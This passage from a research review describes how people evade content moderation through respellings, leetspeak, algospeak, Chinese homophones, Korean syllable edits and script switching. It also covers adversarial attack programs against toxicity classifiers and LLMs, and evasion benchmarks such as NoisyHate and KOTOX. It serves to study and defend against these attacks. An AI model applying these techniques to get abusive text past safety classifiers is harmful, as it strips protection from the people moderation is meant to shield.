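The filter probably caused part of this variety. The words on its list had the most spellings, but they were also among the most common words, so people had more chances to respell them. Better evidence is that about five swear words had far fewer spellings than their popularity would predict, and four of them were not on the list. This suggests that people had less reason to disguise them. However, one short swear word that was not on the list appeared 31 times with an added accent. Some writers may have assumed it was listed, or they may have misspelled it.

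### What people do after a ban or a block

The forum study has no figures from before the filter existed. A better comparison comes from Instagram, which in 2012 stopped showing search results for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders. *Thyghgapp* (2016), by Stevie Chancellor, Munmun De Choudhury and colleagues, covers 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014.

*Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's summary of a study, reports that people almost stopped using 17 hashtags after Instagram restricted them, but replaced them with near copies that differed by a letter or two. The hashtags had an average of 40 variants each, and one had 107.

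Posts with the new hashtags also got 15 to 30 percent more likes and comments than posts with the originals, which is the basis for the headline's claim that the ban made things worse. That claim is less certain than the finding that users respelled the hashtags. Posts with the new hashtags also mentioned self-harm and isolation more often, so the people who adopted them may already have been more deeply involved in the community.

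A hashtag works only if other people search for the same spelling, so users have to settle on variants that others can guess or learn. The writer of an insult can invent a new spelling every time, because the insult only has to be readable once. Some users eventually gave up on respelling. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users who avoided hashtags and other textual clues altogether, so that a filter had no disguised word to find.

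A study of Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, offers better evidence of motive. Roblox replaces forbidden text with hash marks before other players see it, and the writer can immediately try again. An altered spelling on its own could be a typo, but someone who respells a word seconds after the filter has masked it is very probably trying to evade the filter. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded about two million messages from four games and read 12,612 of them, from 94 users whom the filter had repeatedly stopped. Many of these users retyped the masked word with a changed spelling, extra punctuation or leetspeak, and some tried one variant after another. Most often, however, they split the message over several lines.

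The recording method makes the spellings less reliable. Kaushik and Hasan filmed the screen and used software to read the text, so some odd spellings could be the software's mistakes. The software also removed lines that were more than 85 percent similar to another line, to avoid counting the same message twice. That rule could reduce "you are an idiiot" followed by "you are an id1ot" to a single message, which would hide the second attempt.

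On TikTok, "algospeak" refers to the respellings and substitute words that people use to avoid moderation. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Steen and colleagues, who found TikTok users replacing letters with digits, other symbols and emojis. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes a survey that asked people which techniques, including changes to spelling and sound, they had seen and which they had used. Such surveys can show which techniques people know, but people are unlikely to remember how often they have seen each one.

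Heavier disguise can also make a message harder to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested seven large language models on 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation with increasing amounts of algospeak. The models detected the heavily disguised examples less often but also understood them less well. The study included no human readers, and the researchers warn that their examples may not match what people really post.

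### Which words people choose to disguise

The search programs in the previous section use most of their queries to find the word that most affects the classifier's output. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, tested whether people can find that word by intuition. They gave three social media users 100 hateful tweets and asked them to mark, in order of priority, the three words in each tweet that they would disguise to fool a detector. The three largely agreed, with a score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement.

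Aggarwal and Zesch turned these choices into a ranked list and used it to disguise one word per post in four datasets, testing 12 kinds of disguise on 12 classifiers. Disguising a random word had little effect, but disguising the word people would have chosen hurt the classifiers almost as much as disguising one chosen using a classifier's internal parameters. The two rankings were only moderately similar, with a correlation of 0.42, so people can find a word that matters without reproducing a model's ranking.

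An ordinary user can therefore probably skip the most demanding part of a search attack. The user still has to guess which spelling will work, whereas a program would test spellings by trial and error. The study is also small, and its participants were university graduates imagining what a hateful person would do.

### How ANTHRO collects spellings

Instead of inventing disguises, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, built a program called ANTHRO that looks for them in existing text. It found over 600,000 spellings, using the following steps:

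1. The researchers pooled about 18 million sentences from nine collections that they expected to contain abuse. Most were news comments, and the rest included Wikipedia comments, tweets, Reddit posts and search queries.
2. The program gave each distinct word a code for its sound. In the version used for attacks, the code keeps the first two letters, drops any later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar consonants sharing a digit. "Stupid" becomes ST130, where 1 stands for the "p", 3 stands for the "d" and the 0 is filler. The program reads a look-alike such as "0" as the letter it resembles.
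3. It stored all words with the same code together. "Stuupid" and "stupd" also have the code ST130, but so does "stopped".
4. To find alternative spellings of a word, the program looks up its code and keeps only the entries within a chosen edit distance. This is the number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. "Stuupid" is one edit away from "stupid", while "stopped" is three edits away.

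The sound code and the edit distance each remove words that the other would let through. Le and colleagues allowed only one edit in their attacks. That limit excludes "stopped", but it also excludes "stoopid", which any reader would understand, because it is two edits away from "stupid". Most swapped letters are excluded too, since a swap counts as two replacements.

Most of the 600,000 spellings are versions of ordinary words rather than insults, and the program counts versions with different capital letters separately. It can't distinguish deliberate disguises from typos, and it sometimes matches two unrelated words. Ye and colleagues point out that it treats "maim" and "mam" as versions of each other.

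### Do people use the spellings that researchers invent?

Le and colleagues used ANTHRO and three earlier attack programs to generate variants of offensive words, then checked how many of the variants people had really written. The earlier programs were TextBugger and DeepWordBug, covered in the previous section, and VIPER, which replaces letters with similar-looking accented characters. For five very common offensive words, the researchers counted a variant if at least 50 different people had used it on Reddit. For a list of over 3,000 offensive words, they searched 34 million news comments for each variant.

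| Program | Variants of five words used on Reddit | Variants of 3,000 words found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (16,000 of 29,000) |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of 19,000) |

ANTHRO had an advantage because it can only produce spellings that someone has already written. It still scored below 100 percent because the researchers checked its spellings against different text, though much of that text came from the same kinds of sites.

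The comparison among the other three is fairer. VIPER and DeepWordBug produced only 31 variants each for the Reddit test, too few for a precise percentage, but the much larger news test had similar results. Le and colleagues describe DeepWordBug as replacing letters with homoglyphs, although the program can also make ordinary typos. Its low figures are therefore mainly evidence that people rarely use homoglyphs, which are awkward to type on a normal keyboard.

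TextBugger's 51.6 percent probably overstates how natural its spellings are. Reddit has billions of comments, so almost any one-letter typo of a common swear word is likely to appear there many times by accident. TextBugger also sometimes turns a word into a different real word, such as "dumb" into "dub", which people write without meaning to insult anyone. The news test used a smaller body of text and included many rarer insults, which may explain much of the drop to 7.1 percent.

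### ANTHRO as an attack

Le and colleagues attacked classifiers with ANTHRO, using the same kind of search as TextBugger but trying mined spellings instead of invented ones. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, then attacked 200 texts at a time. They counted only cases where the classifier's label changed from abusive to harmless.

The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the three datasets. In the "cleaned" columns, software first removed accents, replaced homoglyphs and corrected spelling.

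| Attack | BERT | BERT, cleaned | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
| VIPER | 7% | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| ANTHRO | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
| ANTHRO with TextBugger | 89% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

The paper's abstract reports success rates for ANTHRO of around 83 percent on BERT and 91 percent on RoBERTa. Those figures come from the last row, for cleaned text, where the program could choose between a mined spelling and one generated by TextBugger. With only mined spellings, it succeeded on cleaned text 63 percent of the time against BERT, slightly less often than TextBugger alone, and 84 percent of the time against RoBERTa.

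ANTHRO did better on RoBERTa largely because RoBERTa distinguishes capital from small letters, while this version of BERT converts everything to lowercase. Many of the mined spellings change only the capitals, as in "democRATs", which is identical to "democrats" once lowercased.

Le and colleagues also tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments, and the combined version reduced what they call its precision to 0.12. Because every comment was toxic, precision in the usual sense would have been 1 if Perspective flagged any of them. The figure is presumably recall, which would mean that Perspective missed 88 percent of the comments.

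In another test, the researchers replaced random words with mined spellings without checking which ones worked. Perspective's result fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they altered a quarter of the words, and to 0.82 when they altered half. This did much less damage than searching for the best spelling of the most important words. People posting comments probably fall between these two tests, because they know which word is the insult but can't see how the score changes.

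### How NoisyHate was made

Ye and colleagues used ANTHRO's spellings to build NoisyHate, a set of 1,339 toxic sentences that other researchers can use to test a classifier. They made it in four steps:

1. They started with about two million public comments that Jigsaw had released with toxicity labels. They removed links, numbers and special characters, and discarded any text that contained a nonstandard English word. About 132,000 texts remained.
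2. They fine-tuned BERT on the Jigsaw comments and used it to find the most influential word in each sentence.
3. They replaced that one word with a spelling from ANTHRO. Because repeated letters dominated ANTHRO's output, they gave rarer kinds of spelling a better chance of selection. This produced 2,120 sentences.
4. Crowd workers judged whether each altered word was a plausible substitute for the original. The researchers dropped sentences where workers could not locate the altered word, which left 1,707, and kept the 1,339 that workers rated highly.

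The altered words fall into five types: repeated letters, missing letters, digits or symbols used as letters, random capitals, and capitals that spell out a second word, as in "repubLIEcans".

With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective correctly flagged 81.4 percent of the original sentences and 67.2 percent of the altered ones, so it missed about 250 originals and about 440 altered sentences. It was the least accurate of the models tested on the original sentences but the most accurate on the altered ones, where BERT came second with 55.7 percent. Since BERT had done at least as well as Perspective on the originals, its accuracy must have fallen by at least 25.7 points, compared with 14.2 for Perspective.

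The comparison may be somewhat unfair to BERT, because a BERT model chose which words to alter, and those words probably mattered more to another BERT model than to Perspective.

The spellings in NoisyHate come from real comments, but a program inserted them into other people's comments, which it had first cleaned. That cleaning discarded comments with nonstandard words, which would have included any whose writers had disguised words themselves. The researchers also chose the mix of spelling types. NoisyHate can therefore be used to test whether a classifier copes with spellings that people use, but the drop from 81.4 to 67.2 percent doesn't measure how much abuse gets past Perspective on a real site.

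### How common is deliberate evasion?

None of these studies measured what share of abusive posts contains a deliberate disguise. The Portuguese forum study comes closest, because its sample was random. Between 13 and 22 percent of all published comments contained at least one disguised swear word, depending on how the 544 disguised words were spread among the comments.

Of the swear words in the sample, 69.5 percent were disguised, but the filter itself raised this figure. If someone typed a listed word normally, the site rejected the comment, so it could not appear in the sample. In Laboreiro's counts, six of the ten most common swear words were on the list, and they account for 382 of the 783 uses. At most 22 of those 382 had the normal spelling, so at least 94 percent were disguised. Among all the other swear words, at most 46 percent were disguised. A researcher would also need the rejected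 comments to find out how often people switch to a disguise.

People also disguise swear words on sites without a filter, such as the news site Yahoo! Buzz. Laboreiro discusses a study of its comments by Sood, Antin and Churchill, who identified the 33 terms most typical of comments with profanity. They found that a list of correctly spelled words would miss 25 of these terms, or 76 percent, and they describe 19 of the 33 as disguised or censored by the writer. These figures count each term once, however often it was used, so they can't be compared with the 69.5 percent from the forum.

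The other field studies can't provide a rate of evasion either. Roblox's filter masked part of about 4 percent of the recorded messages, but that figure doesn't measure how often people got around the filter. Kaushik and Hasan looked for evasion only among users whom the filter had stopped at least seven times. The Chinese posts that Jian and colleagues collected had all evaded a filter, so they can't show how many other posts were caught despite an attempt at evasion, or involved no attempt.

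Swearing is also a poor indicator of abuse. Laboreiro cites a 1997 study by Spertus in which only 12 percent of hostile messages contained vulgar words, and over a third of vulgar messages were not abusive. If that pattern still holds, most hostile comments contain no swear word to disguise, and many of the disguised swear words on the Portuguese forum may have appeared in complaints about football results rather than in abuse.

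## Switching script, spelling system or language

A misspelling such as "idiiot" departs from a standard spelling that a classifier may have learned. Transliteration, which means writing a language in a script other than its usual one, such as Hindi in Latin letters, is common online and has no standard spelling. Many people also code-mix, which means using two or more languages in one message. Either habit can make a classifier miss abuse when nobody is trying to evade it, and an attacker can use either one deliberately.

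### One Hindi word in several spellings

*Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* (Mamta, Ahmad and Ekbal, 2023) gives three ways of writing the Hindi word अच्छा ("good" or "okay") in Latin letters. No authority sets the spelling, and people's choices vary with dialect, accent and region.

| Spelling | Three-character runs shared with "acha" | Bytes | Sound code |
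|---|---|---|---|
| acha | 4 of 4 | 4 | A200 |
| achha | 3 of 4 | 5 | A200 |
| acchha | 2 of 4 | 6 | A200 |
| अच्छा | 0 of 4 | 15 | none |

A word model treats these as four unrelated words. If the training data contain the word 300 times, split evenly among the three Latin spellings, the model gets only 100 examples of each, and any new spelling is still an unknown token. A subword tokenizer trained mostly on English might split "acha" into "ac" and "ha". In a Hindi-English message, "ha" can already be either laughter or a common romanization of the Hindi word for "yes".

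The sound code in the last column comes from Soundex, which is older than the code ANTHRO uses but related to it. All three Latin spellings have the same Soundex code, but so do the English words "ask" and "age". Similarly, the Hindi "yar" (friend) has the same code as "year". Mamta and colleagues therefore gave BERT and RoBERTa both the words and their codes, and trained the models to predict hidden pieces of the words or codes from the rest.

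They then ran a search attack on Hindi-English text, replacing groups of letters with similar-sounding ones. Models trained with sound codes lost less accuracy than the standard versions. The attack often produces spellings that another Hindi speaker might use anyway, so its success also shows that classifiers handle ordinary users' spelling unreliably. In *AdvCodeMix*, Basak and Das (2021) made similar changes and also switched words into their other script to mislead classifiers that label code-mixed text as positive or negative.

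### Bangla and Arabic in Latin letters

Bangla has over 250 million speakers, but researchers have little labeled text to train classifiers on, and even less in Latin letters. Many speakers type in Latin letters because they are used to English keyboards. For *BanTH* (2024), Haider, Shifat and colleagues collected 37,350 romanized YouTube comments and had native speakers label them as hateful or not. The comments contain about 379,000 words, of which 76,000 are distinct, so each spelling appears about five times on average. Any collection this size has many rare words, but inconsistent spelling adds more.

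The best fine-tuned transformers reached an F1 of 0.77, averaged over hateful and harmless comments. GPT-4o reached 0.70 with a plain prompt and 0.71 with the best of the other prompts. Its accuracy with the plain prompt was 74 percent, barely above the roughly 73 percent that a program would get by calling every comment harmless. Asking GPT-4o to first translate the comment into standard Bangla or English made almost no difference to these decisions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

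Pretraining on 243,000 unlabeled romanized texts raised the F1 of multilingual BERT from 0.750 to 0.774. The F1 of XLM-R, which had already been trained on far more multilingual text, went from 0.774 to 0.770.

These scores don't show how much the Latin letters hurt classifier performance, because nobody tested the same comments in Bengali script. In *Hate Speech and Offensive Language Detection in Bengali*, Das, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) labeled 5,000 posts in each script. When they trained models on each set separately, XLM-R did best. But the two sets contain different posts, so differences in content as well as script could explain a gap between their scores.

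Arabic speakers often write in Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters and digits. *Sexism detection* (2021), which introduces a collection of Algerian comments, gives the example "rani fer7ana", meaning "I am happy". The 7 stands for an Arabic consonant that English lacks. A program that undoes English leetspeak could read the 7 as a "t" and change the correctly written "fer7ana" to "fertana". Algerian users also mix in French and English, for example by using the English word "very" in the middle of an Arabic sentence.

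There is much less evidence on Arabizi than on Chinese or Korean. In 2021, *Sexism detection* found only a few studies of Arabic hate speech in any script. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, cites one study of offensive language in Arabizi and another on converting Arabizi to Arabic script. To measure how Arabizi affects a classifier, researchers would need to score the same comments in both scripts.

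### Comments in two languages at once

Perspective originally had a separate model for each language, so a website had to choose one before scoring a comment. For a comment like "acha, but you are an idiot", an English model would probably recognize the insult but not the first word, and a Hindi model might miss the insult. Unusual spelling can also confuse a language detector, as it did with some of the English tweets Kahu and Ahuja altered.

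Jigsaw's replacement was a single byte-reading model for all languages. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues tested it in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) on comments in which a language detector assigned at least a quarter of the text to each of two languages. They used 32,196 comments from Perspective's traffic and 1,664 from a public contest. For comparison, they used the older Perspective model for each comment's main language, or the English model if Perspective had none for that language. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is chance. mT5 is a multilingual subword model from Google.

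| Model | Perspective traffic | Contest comments |
|---|---|---|
| Older Perspective | 0.716 | 0.752 |
| Multilingual BERT, customized by Jigsaw | 0.811 | 0.924 |
| mT5-base | 0.873 | 0.939 |
| Smaller byte-level model | 0.876 | 0.919 |
| Larger byte-level model | 0.902 | 0.945 |

The older Perspective was at a disadvantage on its own traffic because it did not support some of the languages, such as Indonesian. The contest is a fairer comparison because almost all of its comments are in languages that Perspective supported. On the full set of contest comments, most of which use only one language each, the older Perspective had an AUC of 0.877 and the larger byte-level model had 0.937. On the comments that mix languages, Perspective fell to 0.752 while the byte-level model scored 0.945. This is strong evidence that sending a mixed comment to a model for one language makes its classification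 substantially worse.

The evidence that bytes work better than subwords is weaker. The larger byte-level model scored 0.029 higher than mT5-base, which is about the same size, on Perspective's traffic, but only 0.006 higher on the contest comments. The smaller byte-level model scored lower than mT5-base on the contest comments. The byte-level models were also pretrained on billions of online comments, whereas mT5 was pretrained on general web pages.

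On Hindi in Latin script, the larger byte-level model scored 0.968 and mT5-base, which uses a subword tokenizer, scored 0.967. Both had trained on labeled examples of romanized Hindi. With such examples, a subword tokenizer is evidently not a serious handicap, at least for the spellings people normally use.

Lees and colleagues warn that English and other languages in Latin script dominated the comments that mixed languages. In the sample from Perspective's traffic, 97 percent of comments contained English, 39 percent Portuguese and 26 percent romanized Hindi, but only 2 percent contained Russian and 2 percent Arabic. The test is therefore a much better measure of switching between languages than of switching between scripts. Lees and colleagues suspect that reading text as bytes helps more with languages such as Chinese, but they consider their evidence preliminary.

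### Chinese characters that sound alike

Many Chinese characters sound the same or nearly the same, so a writer can replace a forbidden character with a harmless one that sounds like it, and the result may look like normal text. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) give a sentence that literally means "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, concluded that it was an ordinary description.

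*ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of such replacements on 4,582 sentences, half of them offensive. In one version, a program replaced 30 percent of the characters with others that sounded the same. In another, it replaced words with emoji at the same rate, and if no emoji matched a word's meaning, it chose one whose name sounded similar. The table gives F1 averaged over offensive and harmless sentences, with instructions in Chinese for the large language models.

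| Model | Unaltered | Similar sounds | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-based classifier | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

These drops are modest, partly because most of the models were not far above chance to begin with. Xiao and colleagues had favored harmless sentences that contained offensive words, which makes the set difficult even without disguises. Emoji lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.143, from 0.764 to 0.621, when the instructions were in English, compared with 0.042 when they were in Chinese.

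One remedy is to convert the text to pinyin, the official spelling of Mandarin sounds in Latin letters, because characters that sound the same have the same pinyin. When the three smaller language models were given only pinyin, replacing characters with homophones had no effect on them. But they scored only 0.61 to 0.64 on unaltered text, because many unrelated words also share the same pinyin.

Xiao and colleagues also tried giving the models the characters and the pinyin together. They concluded that this made every model worse, but in their own results GPT-4o improved from 0.727 to 0.741 on the sentences with similar-sounding characters. Guo and colleagues later found larger gains on real posts, where F1 for the offensive class rose from 0.597 to 0.651 for GPT-4o and from 0.627 to 0.668 for Qwen2.5-32B. Pinyin probably helps models that can connect it to the characters. But adding it lowered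 GPT-4o's score on Xiao and colleagues' unaltered sentences from 0.796 to 0.763.

The real posts were much harder to classify than the artificial ones. Guo and colleagues collected 500 comments with sound-based spellings from RedNote, a Chinese social network. Half were offensive, and most of the rest were playful or contained typos. GPT-4o caught only 44 percent of the offensive posts, and o3-mini, which had the best F1, caught 54 percent. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its recall to 37 percent, because its reasoning focused on the characters' literal meanings. The posts have no undisguised versions for comparison, so some of the misses may have nothing to do with spelling.

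Replacing characters with Latin letters was less effective than replacing them with similar-sounding characters. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.89 on posts with Latin letters and 0.57 on posts with similar-sounding characters. Latin letters are easier to notice in a Chinese sentence than a wrong character, which can pass as the intended one. However, only 87 of the 500 posts used Latin letters.

Earlier neural networks also missed many real disguises. In *TextShield*, Li, Du and colleagues (2020) trained two networks on 20,000 Chinese texts, half abusive and half normal. The networks correctly classified 88 and 86 percent of ordinary test texts. The researchers then collected 2,000 abusive texts that users had disguised. The networks caught 49 and 35 percent of those with one disguised word.

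Li and colleagues changed the networks so that they represented each character by its shape and pronunciation as well as its meaning. This raised the two figures to as much as 79 and 63 percent. When another model first tried to restore the original text, the figures rose to 92 and 90 percent. Similar-sounding characters were among the hardest to restore, and the model corrected fewer than a fifth of them in abusive texts. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case by searching for characters that sound like words on a list of toxic terms.

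Li and colleagues also adapted TextBugger, one of the search programs that work on English, to make Chinese edits. It fooled the unprotected networks on 86 and 89 percent of texts, but the most robust protected versions on only 22 and 24 percent. Against four commercial moderation services, from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Netease, it succeeded 87 to 94 percent of the time while changing fewer than 1.4 words per text on average. The services may have improved in the six years since.

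Recent models still have trouble with visual disguises. Wang and colleagues asked their twelve models to transcribe the disguised Chinese text, recover the intended message and then judge it. Depending on how strictly the researchers compared the answers, the first error came in reading the characters in 17 to 34 percent of cases, in recovering the message in 10 to 15 percent, and in the final judgment in 27 to 39 percent. Better reading alone would therefore not prevent every error. But many of the wrong judgments probably had little to do with the disguise, since the models often mislabeled unaltered text too.

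### Korean syllable blocks

Korean writing combines two or more letters into a square block for each syllable. The letters ㅎ, ㅏ and ㄴ, for example, form the block 한 (han). Computers usually store the whole block as one character. If a writer changes the vowel to produce 헌 (heon), a reader sees one small stroke in a different place, but a character-level model receives a different character. In a byte-level model's input, two of the block's three bytes change.

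Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, used this and other features of Korean to build KOTOX, a dataset of disguised text. They started with 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences and made three disguised versions of each pair. Their program could:

- change letters within a block while roughly keeping the sound
- replace letters or blocks with similar-looking ones
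- write Korean words in Latin letters or Chinese characters, or foreign words in Korean letters
- rearrange syllables or move spaces
- add symbols and emoji

Each disguised sentence combines two to four of these kinds of change. The table gives F1 scores for three fine-tuned transformers. The first two columns are for models trained on ordinary Korean sentences, and the last is for models trained on disguised ones.

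| Model | Ordinary text | Disguised text | Disguised text, after training on disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.951 | 0.537 | 0.896 |
| RoBERTa | 0.919 | 0.700 | 0.850 |
| HateBERT | 0.767 | 0.659 | 0.717 |

XLM-R was the best model on ordinary text but the worst on disguised text, where it did little better than random guessing. Training it on disguised sentences restored most of its performance without making it worse on ordinary text. It recovered partly because the same rules produced the disguises in the training and test sets.

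Native speakers could still read the disguised text. Three of them restored 500 sentences, and their versions scored 82 out of 100 on a measure of how much short runs of characters overlap with the originals. GPT-4.1 scored 42 on the neutral sentences when given no examples and 53 when given five.

After training HateBERT on disguised text, Lee and colleagues also tested it on each kind of change. It made errors on 27 percent of texts with sound-based changes, 35 percent of those with rearranged syllables or spaces, and 36 percent of those with added symbols. Each text combined several kinds of change, so these figures can't isolate the effect of any one kind.

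Lee and colleagues derived their rules for disguising text from reviews on travel sites such as Agoda and Booking.com, not from abuse. One of their examples contains the phrase "only Koreans can recognize", which suggests that some reviewers were trying to keep hosts or translation software from reading their comments. Three smaller language models trained on KOTOX also became better at restoring 144 real reviews of this kind, but that doesn't show that they would catch more real abuse.

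### When ordinary writing looks like evasion

Some ordinary ways of writing look like attempts to disguise words. The 7 in "fer7ana" looks like leetspeak but is normal Arabizi. Li and colleagues' program treats converting simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones as an attack, but traditional characters are the standard script in Taiwan and Hong Kong. One of the harmless examples in KOTOX swaps letters in the Korean for "the doggy is cute" to make popular internet slang.

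A site that treats unusual writing itself as a sign of abuse will mostly punish people who have done nothing wrong. Nearly three quarters of the romanized Bangla comments in BanTH were not hateful, though many came from videos about politics and news. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues warn against using mixed scripts, dialect spelling or creative typography as evidence of harm.

If a classifier can't detect abuse in romanized Bangla, people who write in it get less protection than people who write in English, even when their abusers make no effort to hide. Training on labeled examples of ordinary romanized and mixed writing makes the classifier less likely to flag text because of its form and more likely to recognize an insult in it.

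GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 6 of the 250 harmless RedNote posts, but it also missed more than half of the offensive ones, so it may have taken most of the posts literally. A model that understood more of the disguises would also have to distinguish jokes from insults more often. Qwen2.5-72B caught 59 percent of the offensive posts but wrongly flagged 38 of the harmless ones.

### Which findings carry over from English

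Search attacks work about as well in Chinese as in English. When Li and colleagues ran TextBugger on English movie reviews, it fooled unprotected networks 78 to 88 percent of the time, close to its results on Chinese abuse. A version of their defense without the pronunciation part lowered that rate to between 27 and 35 percent. Training on disguised text helped in Korean, as it did against most of Gröndahl and colleagues' attacks in English.

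Other findings depend on the script. Removing spaces was the most damaging attack on English word models, but it can't be used in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. The lack of spaces also makes Chinese disguises harder to correct, because a program must decide where each word begins and ends before it can tell that a character is wrong. A spell checker can usually detect a misspelled English insult because it isn't a word, but a Chinese insult written with similar-sounding characters may consist entirely of correctly written words.

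Writers also use digits differently in different languages. Chinese writers often choose them for their sound instead of their shape, so 4 can stand for the word for "die", which differs from the word for "four" only in tone. A table that turns digits back into English letters would be useless for Chinese and would damage ordinary Arabizi.

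## Whether readers still find the altered text toxic

Several teams have shown altered texts to people to check whether the texts are still abusive, but they asked different questions, and a good answer to one is easy to mistake for a good answer to another:

- Can readers work out the original word?
- Does the sentence keep its meaning?
- Is it as offensive as before?
- Does it look like something a person wrote?

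An altered comment can be readable or look natural without still seeming toxic. Gil and colleagues lowered Perspective's toxicity score for a comment from 0.93 to 0.22 by changing "This article sucks" to "This article xuxks". Most readers can probably guess the word, but they may find the comment more odd than rude. Changing "garbage" to "garage" looks like an ordinary typo but may remove the insult.

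| Test | Who judged | Their task |
|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | ten native English speakers | rate how toxic a comment is |
| Gil and colleagues | five annotators | say whether a sentence is toxic |
| Shen and colleagues | three of the researchers | say whether a text is still hateful toward the same group |
| Le and colleagues | crowd workers and professional annotators | choose which of two altered texts keeps the meaning better, or looks more human |
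| Ye and colleagues | crowd workers, five per sentence | rate how well the altered word could replace the original |

Only the first three tests asked about offensiveness.

### Can readers recover the word?

A text that spread online in the early 2000s claimed that people can easily read words with jumbled letters, citing Cambridge University research that never took place. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested the claim in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*. They tracked the eye movements of 30 students reading 80 sentences, in which about 40 percent of the words had two neighboring letters swapped.

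| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half of them said they hadn't understood a few of the words. A reader can miss a word in an ordinary sentence and still get the point, but the altered word in an abusive comment is often the insult itself, so a reader who misses it may not find the comment toxic.

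Letter swaps inside a word are the easiest to read, and people often don't notice them, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge. They are harder when they cross the boundary between two parts of a word. Rayner and colleagues give the example of "susnhine", which slows readers more than "sunhsine". By the same logic, "blochkead" should be harder to read than "blokchead".

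Replacing letters impairs reading more than swapping them. In a 1975 experiment that Rayner and colleagues summarize, reading took twice as long when similar-looking letters replaced some of the letters inside words. It took three times as long with dissimilar letters inside words, and four times as long with dissimilar letters at the beginning. Comprehension also suffered, except with similar-looking letters inside words.

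These results support Gröndahl and colleagues' rule of leaving the first and last letters unchanged in their typos. Text may be harder to read when an attack chooses letters only for their effect on a classifier. "Xuxks", for example, begins with a dissimilar letter, the hardest kind of change to read. But an attack may alter only one or two words, so the delay in reading the whole comment would be much smaller than in these experiments.

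Readers seem to cope well with leetspeak. In *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008) flashed a word containing digits for about a twentieth of a second, masked by other symbols, and then showed a normal word. People recognized the normal word substantially faster when the flashed word was its leetspeak version. They evidently process look-alike digits as letters very early in reading. The experiments measured only recognition speed, so they can't show whether an insult in leetspeak is as offensive as one spelled normally.

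Findings on combined edits are less consistent. *Reading without spaces* (2019) describes two earlier studies with contradictory results on whether swapped letters are harder to read when the text also has no spaces.

### Does the sentence keep its meaning and look human?

Le and colleagues compared spellings from ANTHRO, their collection of real users' misspellings, with those generated by TextBugger. They took toxic comments on which both attacks had fooled BERT, and showed people the original with the two altered versions. In one group of tasks, people chose which version kept the meaning better. In another, they chose which was more likely to have been written by a human. They could also say they couldn't decide.

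In the table, 0.5 means no preference, and 1 means everyone preferred the version named on the left to TextBugger's. The combined attack could use spellings from either source.

| Comparison with TextBugger | Crowd workers | Professional annotators |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO, keeps the meaning | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| ANTHRO, looks human | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Combined attack, keeps the meaning | 0.64 | 0.68 |
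| Combined attack, looks human | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The paper's abstract reports that ANTHRO was over 50 percent better than TextBugger at preserving meaning. That percentage is the improvement over a score of 0.5, so it doesn't mean ANTHRO preserved the meaning of 50 percent more comments. Each figure comes from only 42 to 51 comparisons, but the preference for ANTHRO is too strong to be chance.

The combined attack preserved meaning less well than ANTHRO alone, but its text looked just as human. Le and colleagues explain that a few natural misspellings are enough to make a sentence look human, while one bad misspelling can spoil its meaning. The combined attack also had the paper's highest success rates, so the version that fooled classifiers most often was probably not the one that best preserved what the comments said.

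When people explained their choices, they said that "stuupid" looked like a genuine typo, while "sutpid" did not. Some relied on spellings they remembered from Reddit or YouTube, and some searched Reddit to see whether anyone used a word. These are sensible ways to judge whether a person wrote a comment, but they have little to do with whether it is insulting. The judgments are also relative, so one version of an insult can be chosen over another even if both are garbled.

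Workers who rated sentences for NoisyHate, the dataset by Ye and colleagues, accepted 78.4 percent of them. That figure excludes 413 sentences that the researchers had already dropped because workers couldn't point to the altered word. Counting those as failures lowers the acceptance rate to 63 percent, though some of the dropped sentences may have been readable and simply gone to careless workers.

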